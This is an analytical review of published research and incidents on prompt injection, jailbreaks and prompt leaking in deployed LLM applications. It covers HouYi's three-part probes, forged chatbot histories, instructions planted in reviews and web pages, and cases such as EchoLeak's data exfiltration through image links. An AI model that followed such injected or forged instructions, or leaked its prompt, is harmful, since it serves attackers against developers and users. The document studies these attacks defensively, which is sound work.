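Liu and colleagues tested a business tool they call DecisionAI. A user types in a decision, such as whether to do a PhD, and the application rephrases it, lists arguments for and against, and judges whether it is feasible. When the testers typed a request to print "hello world", the application rephrased the request and analysed its pros and cons. The rephrasing also removed any line breaks. The model treated the input as material to analyse, including any order to ignore earlier instructions.

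Format requirements and time limits also protected products in the pilot, probably by accident. Some applications accept only input and output in a certain format, so a hijacked answer never reaches the screen. Others work in several steps with a time limit on each, and a hijacked model may take too long to answer.

HouYi, the method that Liu and colleagues then built, fits each probe to the product. The probe has three parts:

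- An opening that suits the application, such as an ordinary decision for DecisionAI. It keeps the application on its normal path, so the later steps have something valid to process.
- A separator, which makes the application's own job look finished, so that the model reads the next words as a new request.
- A payload, worded to fit the format and length of the application's usual answers. For DecisionAI, the tester could ask for "teapot" to appear as one of the listed advantages.

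To write the opening, a language model reads the product's documentation and some sample questions and answers. It infers what the product does, what kind of input it takes and how it formats its replies. HouYi then tests the prompt using a payload with a known answer. If the test fails, HouYi changes the opening and the separator and tries again. Once a test succeeds, HouYi keeps both and swaps in other payloads.

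Liu and colleagues ran HouYi on the ten pilot products and 26 others. Their five payloads were meant to make the application reveal its prompt, write code, add a fixed word to its answer, write a spam email, or persuade users to give their age. They tried each payload five times, checked the results by hand, and counted a product as vulnerable if any payload worked. Of the 36 products, 31 were vulnerable, and in 27 of those, every payload that applied worked on all five tries.

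Eight of the ten pilot products were among the 31. This is the study's best evidence that fitting the probe to the product matters, although HouYi could also adjust after failed attempts, while the generic templates stayed the same.

The count of 31 probably overstates the number of real weaknesses. It includes both chatbots from the pilot (an AI companion and a product that answers questions on various topics), and a general chatbot that writes a sorting program on request may be working as intended. The 13 products that responded to the request for their prompt are better evidence. A model can generate a plausible but false prompt, though, so Liu and colleagues had to ask the vendors to confirm leaks. Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that its leak was genuine.

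### Separators and the products that resisted

Liu and colleagues also ran three versions of HouYi, each limited to one type of separator. The version that used special characters such as line breaks found the fewest vulnerable products, since some applications strip these characters and others treat whatever follows as more data. The version that switched languages between the separator and the payload did better, and succeeded on one product that the other two missed. The most successful version used a separator based on meaning, which refers to the task the application has just done, for example by asking it to explain its last answer, and then presented the payload as a further task. This is similar to fake completion, but the model has a real answer to refer to.

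The full version found more vulnerable products than any of the three. The advantage of language switching comes from a single product, so it is weak evidence that a tester needs every type.

The idea for HouYi's separator came from SQL injection, where punctuation reliably ends a database command. No phrase ends a subject as reliably for a language model, so HouYi needs feedback from the target.

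Liu and colleagues offer explanations for the five products that resisted:

- Three products used models built for a single purpose, such as writing stories, instead of a general-purpose model.
- One parsed, refined and reformatted the model's output before showing anything to the user.
- One passed the model's text to a second model that turned it into speech.

These are reasonable guesses, but the researchers did not test them by changing one feature at a time. They acknowledge that the speech product may only have needed a more carefully written payload.

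HouYi also got past six common defences on open-source projects, including tags around the user's input and a second model that screens it. Liu and colleagues checked this by hand and reported no success rates, so their results don't show how much each defence weakened the attack.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors, and ten confirmed them, including Notion, a workspace product with more than 20 million users. They also estimated that abuse of one free product, Parea, could cost its developer $259 a day. That figure is closer to a maximum than a forecast because it assumes 90,000 tokens a minute, around the clock, at $0.002 per thousand tokens. The 2023 prices and the success rates are now out of date. Liu and colleagues expected some of the weaknesses to disappear as products and models changed, so the study's method is now more useful than its count of vulnerable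 applications.

### Applications that do other jobs

HouYi's results mixed products that broke a rule with products that did something extra. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) separate the two more carefully in *Beyond Jailbreak*. They note that developers of older software have to build every function, while developers who start with a language model get thousands of abilities at once and have to restrict the application to a few.

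They call the tasks that an application should do its capability space. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the limits that the developer adds and $T$ the set of intended tasks. For an input $a$ and a task $t$, they want

$$P_M(a,t \mid C) > 0 \ \text{ if } t \in T, \qquad P_M(a,t \mid C) \to 0 \ \text{ if } t \notin T$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the application completes the task. They define three ways for this to go wrong:

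- In a capability downgrade, an input makes the application do its own job badly, as when hidden text gets an unqualified applicant a "yes".
- In a capability upgrade, the application does a job outside $T$, as when the screener writes a poem.
- In a capability jailbreak, the application breaks both the developer's limits and the provider's safety rules.

Almost every application would meet the literal definition of an upgrade, because a language model rarely gives any task a probability of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted applications into 20 categories, such as education, weather and coding, and counted an upgrade only when an application could do tasks from at least 15 of them.

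Researchers collected descriptions of 807,207 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe, a store that offers models from many companies. They tested the 50 most popular applications in each store, except one that had disappeared. The tested applications accounted for at least 46% of user activity in each store.

To test for upgrades, the researchers used ordinary tasks from each category and ten general questions, such as how many seasons there are in a year. For jailbreaks, they asked for malicious tasks first in plain words and then in wording taken from published attacks. They counted a request as resisted only after three refusals. GPT-4o judged the answers, and volunteers who checked 300 of its judgments found 283 correct. Its mistakes were mostly on requests for images, where it sometimes accepted a written description instead.

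| Store | Applications tested | Answered the general questions | Did a malicious task, plain wording | Did a malicious task, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 50 | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze | 50 | 46 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 42 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| All | 199 | 172 | 17 | 178 |

Of the 199 applications, 144 passed the threshold for upgrades: 49 in the GPT Store, 35 in Coze and 60 in the other two. The paper's abstract describes the 178 as applications that did either tasks from more than 15 categories or malicious tasks, but the detailed results show that all 178 did a malicious task. At least 181 must have done one or the other, because at least three GPT Store applications passed the upgrade threshold without doing a malicious task.

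The figure of 178 is also a generous measure of jailbreaking, because an application counted if it completed one malicious task, while a jailbroken application is by definition able to do any task. In the GPT Store, 60% of the applications failed against only one of the attack wordings, which suggests a gap in the model's safety training that most of these applications shared.

The 17 applications that did malicious tasks with no adversarial wording are more worrying, because anybody could have found the problem by asking. Zhang and colleagues suspect the developers caused it with system prompts that told the model never to refuse a user. The researchers tried such an instruction in their own applications and found that it could override the model's safety training. A developer who only wants the application to be helpful could make this mistake.

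### Limits that developers do and don't write

Some developers on AgentBuilder make their system prompts public. Zhang and colleagues scored 11,176 of them with a language model and found that 43.41% set no limits on what the application should do. The prompts all come from one store, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

To test whether limits help, the researchers built pairs of applications in all four stores, one with an unrestricted prompt and one with the same prompt plus explicit limits. The limits reduced the number of unrelated tasks the applications performed by 5.3% to 80%. In the best case, on AgentBuilder, the application performed 15 of 21 types of unrelated task without the limits and three with them. The same limits had much less effect on Claude 3 Haiku in Poe.

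Other features restricted applications more firmly. Of the 199 popular applications, 27 did not answer the general questions, and these rarely did tasks from other categories either. Some followed a fixed sequence of steps, such as an IQ test with ten set questions. Others turned every input into an image. A third kind told the model to check that each question was on topic, which was less reliable because the check depends on the model.

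Stores can also add abilities that the developer never wanted. GPT Store applications come with web search and image generation by default, and many could therefore produce pictures on request. Zhang and colleagues found a divorce advice application on AgentBuilder that could use Baidu Maps. They judged that 117 of the 258 applications with the map tool did not need it.

Zhang and colleagues tested downgrades on six small open models, not on the 199 applications. They wrote 2,790 pairs of cases across 28 scenarios, including résumé screening. Each pair had a normal version and one with misleading material added. In a presentation of the work, they describe two kinds of added material: text that only the model can detect, such as invisible characters, and irrelevant sentences that distract it. The added material led to wrong answers in 24% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, the most resistant model,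 and 36% on Mistral 7B, the least resistant. Some of these errors may be ordinary distraction, which a badly written résumé could cause without an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues could not contact the developers directly. They reported their results to the stores and were waiting for further discussions when they published. They tested only public applications, so the results don't directly cover tools that companies use internally, such as résumé screeners.

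### Security failure or loose specification

If a gardening application writes a poem about teapots, the developer may have forgotten to forbid poems or may not mind them. Zhang and colleagues couldn't see the system prompts of most of the 199 applications, so their 144 upgrades probably include both cases.

If the developer set no limit, a model that writes a poem has probably done what its provider intended. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should follow the higher-ranking instruction when instructions conflict, and the aim is to leave users and developers as much freedom as safety allows. A system prompt that doesn't mention poems creates no conflict, so the poem is off-design behaviour only if the developer wanted something the prompt left out.

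In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) take the stricter view that an application has lost control if it answers a forbidden question, even harmlessly, and that this may be a warning sign of more serious failures. They tested 20 open models as 21 kinds of assistant, with system prompts that listed what each assistant must refuse. They asked off-topic general-knowledge questions, first in plain form and then rewritten to look relevant to the assistant's job.

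On average, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse about 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that is the difference between the two rates.) Mistral 24B refused 76% of the disguised questions, the highest share in English, but it also refused 27% of the legitimate ones.

These developers' instructions were explicit, so loose specification can't explain the failures. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the number of unrelated tasks fell from 15 to three. The 12 that disappeared were due to a missing limit, and the three that remained were failures to enforce one. A tester should therefore read the system prompt, if possible, before reporting an unrelated task as a security weakness. If the prompt doesn't mention such tasks, the tester should instead suggest rewriting it.

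Developers may want to prevent even tasks they haven't forbidden, such as writing poems, because they pay for each response. But a report should list applications that write poems separately from those that give out customers' addresses, because a single count of "vulnerable applications" hides the difference.

### Forged histories in website chatbots

Many small companies add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, a ready-made component that passes visitors' messages to a commercial model. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 of these plugins. They searched a public archive of web pages for traces of the plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. They also checked 200 sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125.

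The software around the model has to keep a copy of the conversation to resend with each message. Some plugins keep the copy on a server. Eight of the 17 plugins, found on about 8,000 of the websites, left it in the visitor's browser and accepted the history the browser sent back without checking that it was genuine.

A visitor can edit the conversation history before sending it, and can include an answer that the chatbot never gave. With seven of the eight plugins, the visitor can also add a new message labelled as coming from the developer. None of the eight showed the website's owner any sign of the forgery.

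The instruction hierarchy gives little protection here, because a forged label makes the instruction appear to come from a more trusted source. According to *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025), safety training also doesn't usually teach a model that a message in its own name could be fake.

Kaya and colleagues tested the weakness on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. They asked each chatbot for its system prompt, a request that changes nothing on the site. A plain request worked on 1% of sites. A forged developer message worked on 56%, and a forged chatbot message on 55%. At least one of these methods worked on 219 sites, or 73%.

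The researchers didn't know the true prompts, so they counted a leak when an answer contained at least three sentences that looked like a developer's instructions. The gap between 1% and 56% may also overstate the effect of forgery, because the plain request differed from the forged messages in wording as well as in its label.

About three-quarters of the prompts leaked from website chatbots were small variations on a template, mostly the plugin maker's own, and 31% were exact copies. About 97% of the leaked prompts told the chatbot to turn away unrelated questions, whereas 43% of the public prompts on AgentBuilder set no limits. The two groups of applications differ in many ways, but ready-made templates probably explain part of the gap. If so, a plugin maker can add limits to thousands of chatbots by changing one template.

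### Role boundaries and hardened prompts

To separate the effects of wording and labels, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a water bottle shop's chatbot. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and sent it the same instructions either as an ordinary user message or under a forged label.

They used three system prompts based on those they had found. The loose one told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. The hardened one prohibited tasks outside the chatbot's role, and the third also explicitly banned coding. The three payloads were meant to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short program, and misuse a staff notification tool by posting the attacker's link to a company-wide channel.

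Each figure in the table comes from 110 runs, ten on each model.

| Payload | How the instruction arrived | Loose prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | User message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Forged chatbot message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Write a program | User message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Write a program | Forged chatbot message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
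| Misuse the staff tool | User message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Misuse the staff tool | Forged chatbot message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

Only OpenAI's models accepted extra developer messages in the middle of a conversation. On those five models, forged developer messages produced the program in 98% of runs with the loose prompt, 62% with the hardened one and 24% with the coding ban. Ordinary user messages never produced it. Kaya and colleagues put the overall advantage of forgery at three to eight times, but the table shows that this depends heavily on the payload. The ratio can't be calculated where user messages never succeed.

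Hardening made nearly all user messages that asked for the system prompt or a program fail. Forged requests for a program also succeeded less often, especially when the prompt explicitly banned coding. A developer who knows which unrelated task people will try can therefore prevent much of this misuse by adding a sentence to the prompt that bans the task.

Hardening the prompt did not reduce tool misuse through user messages. Four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three from Google, account for 40 of the 41 successful attacks with the loose prompt. Attacks on the other seven models almost always failed with either prompt. Forged messages led to tool misuse more often with the hardened prompt, but this may not be a real effect, because they worked either every time or never on most models, and three models account for the whole increase.

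The results are also evidence against Lei and colleagues' suggestion to use unrelated tasks as a general warning sign. With a hardened prompt, none of the 11 models wrote the program in response to user messages, yet the same chatbots posted the attacker's link 38% of the time. A test that asks only for poems or code could pass an application that lets anyone use its tools.

A stricter instruction for the tool helped more. Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instruction, for instance to permit only the channel and topics the developer had chosen, and attack success fell by 40% to 75%. The paper's conference reviewers noted that nobody had tested the proposed defences against strong adaptive attackers.

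Prompt hardening may also look better in this experiment than it does in use. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent published attack wordings to 1,200 applications in six stores and got system prompts from 1,064 of them. When they could not ask the developer to confirm a leak, they counted it only if at least seven of ten tries gave consistent answers and two reviewers agreed.

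About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 136 applications that resisted had such instructions, but even if all did, about 80% of the applications with instructions would have leaked. Kaya and colleagues tested only a few wordings, chosen to compare labels rather than to find the strongest attack, which may explain why hardening looked almost perfect against user messages.

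The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what it contains. All the leaked prompts showed how the application worked, but only 1.6% contained credentials, such as access keys for outside services. Developers can avoid the worst leaks by keeping credentials out of their prompts.

### Instructions planted in reviews

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the company's website so the chatbot can answer questions about its products, but they don't distinguish the company's descriptions from text that strangers have posted. Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 shopping sites with working chatbots, 36 of which showed customer reviews on their product pages. They asked those 36 chatbots about customers' complaints, and 13 answered with details from reviews. Anyone who can post a review on those 13 sites can therefore put text into the chatbot's context.

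Seven plugins also gave this text the authority of a developer message. To measure the effect, the researchers used their copy of the shop to plant a review that told the chatbot to search the web for a competitor's bottles and show the results. An ordinary customer then asked about the product. When the plugin added the review to the system prompt, the attack succeeded in 32% to 41% of runs, depending on the system prompt. When the plugin labelled the review as a tool result, the attack succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs.

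Some more capable models were especially vulnerable when the review was part of the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review's instructions in 70% to 90% of runs in that case, but hardly ever when the review came as a tool result. A model that closely follows its developer's instructions will also follow a stranger's if the plugin mixes the two together.

### What the vendors fixed

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server and introduced stricter templates, which also banned coding. The templates for the plugin's tools remained weak.

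The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but said that some customers' set-ups depend on editing messages. It now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other makers had not fixed the weakness by publication. The seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites in April 2025, though some of those chatbots would not have been working. The makers of the two most popular plugins also learned about the risk posed by reviews, but neither had acted on it.

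Checking the conversation history is routine work for a web developer. A plugin can keep the conversation on its server, or attach a digital signature to each genuine message and reject any message without one. Either method stops a visitor from forging messages, however the model would have responded to them, but not from typing a persuasive one. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), nobody has published a common stress test for such checks, so developers have no good way to compare them.

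Vendors are less sure what to do about leaked prompts. Yang and colleagues reported their leaks to all six stores. Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the others assigned no severity. According to OpenAI's public policy, problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty programme because nobody can fix them one at a time.

### How much lies in the model

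Liu and colleagues tested finished products with HouYi and varied only the probe, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the model and how much from the application. The products that resisted differed from the others in both model and application.

Applications in the GPT Store share a model and responded to malicious requests in much the same way, which suggests that the model mattered more than each developer's prompt. No GPT Store application carried out a malicious task requested in plain wording, while 13 Coze applications did. But the two stores differ in their models, developers and default tools, any of which could explain the difference.

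The water-bottle shop is the best evidence, because Kaya and colleagues changed the model, the prompt and the label separately. When the request was to write a program, most of the weakness was in the application. All 11 models refused with a hardened prompt and an honest label, but forging the label raised the compliance rate from 0% to 38%. When the request was to misuse the staff tool, most of the weakness was in the model, since the same user message worked every time on four models and almost never on the other seven, and the system prompt made no difference.

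The planted review's success depended on both the model and the application. Labelling the review as a tool result cut its average success rate to a third or less of the rate when it was in the system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed it in eight of ten runs with the strictest prompt, the tool label and tags around the text. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may resist better, and results could then depend more on the application.

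A model's weakness does less damage if the application leaves the model fewer choices. In the shop, the model picked the channel for each staff notification. The hardened tool instructions were meant to make it choose correctly, but they still left the choice to it. A plugin that fixed the channel in its own code would have kept the attacker's link out of the company-wide channel on all 11 models.

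A developer can find the source of a weakness in the résumé screener by sending the same "teapot" probe twice. The first goes through the finished product in an uploaded file, and the second goes straight to the model, with the same system prompt and the résumé labelled as a tool result. If only the first succeeds, the program is probably giving the résumé too much authority. If both succeed, the developer needs a different model, or a program that ignores any model output except a valid answer.

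## Incidents and attacks found in the wild

The audits show what researchers could make products do with purpose-written probes. Other people also write probes, for amusement, for money or to keep AI systems away from their websites. Researchers have collected some of these from forums and web pages, and a few have been in the news.

### Jailbreaks that people share

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and added two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the posters' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag.

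Many jailbreaks found in the wild are templates like those testers use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes the top entry in June 2023 on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which entries worked. The entry ended with a marked slot for the user's own request.

Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. Most groups were small, and on average two accounts shared each one for 42 days. For the 11 largest, an average of 24 accounts shared each group across seven sources for 208 days. A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. One group took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another to keep it private and avoid detection.

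Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a 2025 survey, suggests that many ordinary people who try jailbreaks want to explore the chatbot's limits, amuse themselves or get information it refuses to give. But 28 accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, in effect running adaptive tests by hand, and one produced 36 jailbreaks in 250 days.

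Five of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. They measured those success rates on model versions from March 2023, so the results don't show that the oldest jailbreak worked for all 240 days. On the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective ones then raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more than it fixed the underlying weakness.

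Piet and colleagues measured how quickly such collections go out of date. They trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and ran it on data from the following months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, kept it accurate, so the templates must have changed gradually. However, the researchers reconstructed part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks according to their votes on JailbreakChat, which may not reflect how often people used each one.

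Piet and colleagues built a second detector for jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. Much as a tester would, it separates the template from the payload, puts several known harmful requests into the template, and checks whether a model answers them. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks with a 1% false alarm rate, and it caught some machine-written attacks that the retrained detector had missed.

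### Newer collections

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the rewritten prompts on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Few rewriting methods worked on more than one company's models. Emotional appeals succeeded in 4.9% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for encodings such as Base64.

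Shen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 68.5% on GPT-3.5, but this isn't comparable with the 2.0% from Gasmi and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups, which had probably lasted because they worked. Gasmi and colleagues tested everything they found and, as in the test by Rall and colleagues, their rewriting may have weakened some prompts. They also counted 44.9% of the answers as neutral, a category that includes partial compliance, so a looser judge would have reported many more successes. Elsewhere their paper gives success rates of 11% and 17% for two groups of prompts that together make up the whole collection, which is hard to reconcile with 2.0%. The prompts probably worked much less often than in 2023, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

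Publicly shared jailbreaks still work on some small models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a test of 73 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and other sources. Of the runs that finished, 49 of 53 succeeded on Gemma 3 1B, 36 of 52 on Llama 3.2 3B and one of 55 on a small DeepSeek model. A developer who runs the résumé screener on a small model should therefore test it with public jailbreaks, even if they no longer work on the largest models.

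### Instructions hidden on web pages

Anyone can put instructions for AI systems on a web page, and three reports from 2026 describe searches for them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. The matches were then reviewed by hand or in groups, and more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The rest were 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

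The researchers found another 3,300 or so with Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers. The table groups the combined 15,387 injections by aim, and those with more than one aim appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites (hosts) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
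| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections are defensive. Some employers, for example, hide instructions in job application forms that only an AI system would follow, so they can spot applicants who use one to apply. Applicants use the same technique when they hide white text in résumés to influence AI screeners.

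The injections' wording is repetitive. About 99% tell the model to drop its current task, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. This is partly because some websites repeat the same sentence on every page. The second most common template, for example, appears 1,463 times on only two hosts. But the most common one, which asks for random numbers, appears on 373 hosts, so some templates do spread across sites.

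About 87% of the injections are invisible to people. More than half are in HTTP headers, which a server sends before a page, so an application that extracts only the page's text never passes these to its model.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in all. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, but in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is invisible. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. The HTML figure understates how often models comply, however, because about a fifth of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

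These rates are for old-fashioned wording in a summarising task, and are a poor guide to how well an adaptive attacker would do. They do show that stripping a page down to its text can make an application easier to attack. Résumé screeners do the same to PDFs.

Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for known injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether a passage was out of place, and had people review the matches. Most of the remaining passages were pranks, business promotion, advice for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI systems out. One website tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners, without the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

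Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. The archive leaves out most social media.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 22 techniques for hiding or wording injections and concluded that attackers were actively using them as weapons. In its data, 28.6% of the injections aimed only at irrelevant output, and 14.2% aimed to destroy data. But Unit 42 rated severity by the author's intent, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system would obey. About 85% of the injections relied on simple persuasion, such as claiming special authority, which fits Google's description of low sophistication better than Unit 42's conclusion.

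In a more serious case from Unit 42, a page selling "military glasses" with fake customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The scammer had combined one payload with many methods, including invisible text, encodings and several languages, and had labelled the methods in the page's code. A tester would organise a set of test cases in almost the same way. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

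Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published evidence of such attacks in the same week as Google. But all these searches cover the places easiest to search. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate, while about 1% of the real résumés that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched contained hidden material. Most of that material contained no instructions, but if even a tenth of it did, injections would be over a hundred times as common in those résumés as on the web. People seem to plant text where they expect an AI system to make a decision about them.

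### Four incidents

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to accept one dollar for a new SUV and call the offer legally binding. The visitor had first given the chatbot an instruction for answering every message, which it followed. The dealership did not honour the offer.

A tester could have found this weakness with a harmless payload, by telling the chatbot to end every reply with "teapot" and then asking about opening hours. If the answer ended with "teapot", that would have shown that any visitor could give the chatbot standing instructions. To learn how much damage this could do, the tester would have needed a payload about prices, which a general-purpose library is unlikely to contain.

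Zhang and colleagues describe a translator that Rednote, a Chinese social media app, quickly added in early 2025 for Americans arriving from TikTok. Users found that they could make it do unrelated tasks. Rednote paid for each of those answers, and heavy use of this kind can also slow a service down for other users.

It is easy to test whether a translator follows instructions in its input, because it should translate any command it receives. If a user submits the Chinese for "write a poem about teapots", the translator should return that sentence in English, not a poem. A few dozen such commands in different languages and templates would probably have exposed the problem before release, and a program could have checked most of the answers.

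In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

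Microsoft's detector for injected instructions missed the email, then the filter on outside links missed the image's address, and the browser's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could forward the request.

A fixed library of templates might not have revealed EchoLeak, because the detector would probably have stopped the best-known ones at the first step. Microsoft's testers could have switched the detector off, put an invented secret in a test mailbox, and checked whether any planted email could send the secret to a server they controlled. Rall and colleagues judged success the same way. Testing without the detector would have shown that nothing else prevented an email from causing a leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

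In 2026, a project called Chipotlai Max turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a free backend for coding tools, according to a report by the web-hosting company Vercel cited in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A single probe asking for a short program would have shown that the chatbot wrote code. Chipotle's server also answered requests from software unrelated to its website. Finding that fault takes an ordinary security test rather than prompt templates. Limits on use would have reduced the cost.

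Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that give other programs free access to AI products, 93% of them created in 2026. More than half use general assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which will write code for anyone. The count is therefore good evidence that people want free access to models, but it is little help in estimating how many specialised chatbots they have diverted.

### Missing failures and selective publicity

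An incident shows that an attack is possible, but without a count of failed attempts it doesn't show how often the attack works. Nobody has published how many other visitors tried and failed to get a cheap car from the Watsonville chatbot, or how many emails like Aim Security's would have failed.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) classed 73,941 of 2.2 million real chatbot conversations as failed jailbreaks and 36,288 as successful ones, a success rate of 33%. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages were toxic, and as a success if the replies were toxic too. This rule includes insults and misses polite requests for something dangerous. They also found the attempts hardly more complex than ordinary conversation, but that may be true only of rude messages, not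 of real jailbreaks.

The incidents that get publicity tend to be amusing or severe. A chatbot offering a car for one dollar makes a good screenshot, and finding a leak in an office assistant builds a security company's reputation. If a résumé screener approves an unqualified applicant, the approval looks like any other, and the applicant has every reason to keep quiet. Amusing cases can also be false. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who try to expose suspected bots by telling them to ignore their instructions, and its example is a widely shared screenshot that nobody has verified.

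Companies also choose what to disclose. Outsiders can't check Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Google published a growth rate without the numbers behind it. Security companies, by contrast, have an incentive to publicize alarming cases, which help sell their products.

Developers have better evidence in their own logs, which include the attempts that failed. The developer of the résumé screener can save the text extracted from each file and search it for instructions and for passages that a human reader couldn't see. Rerunning the screener without those passages would show how often they changed the answer.
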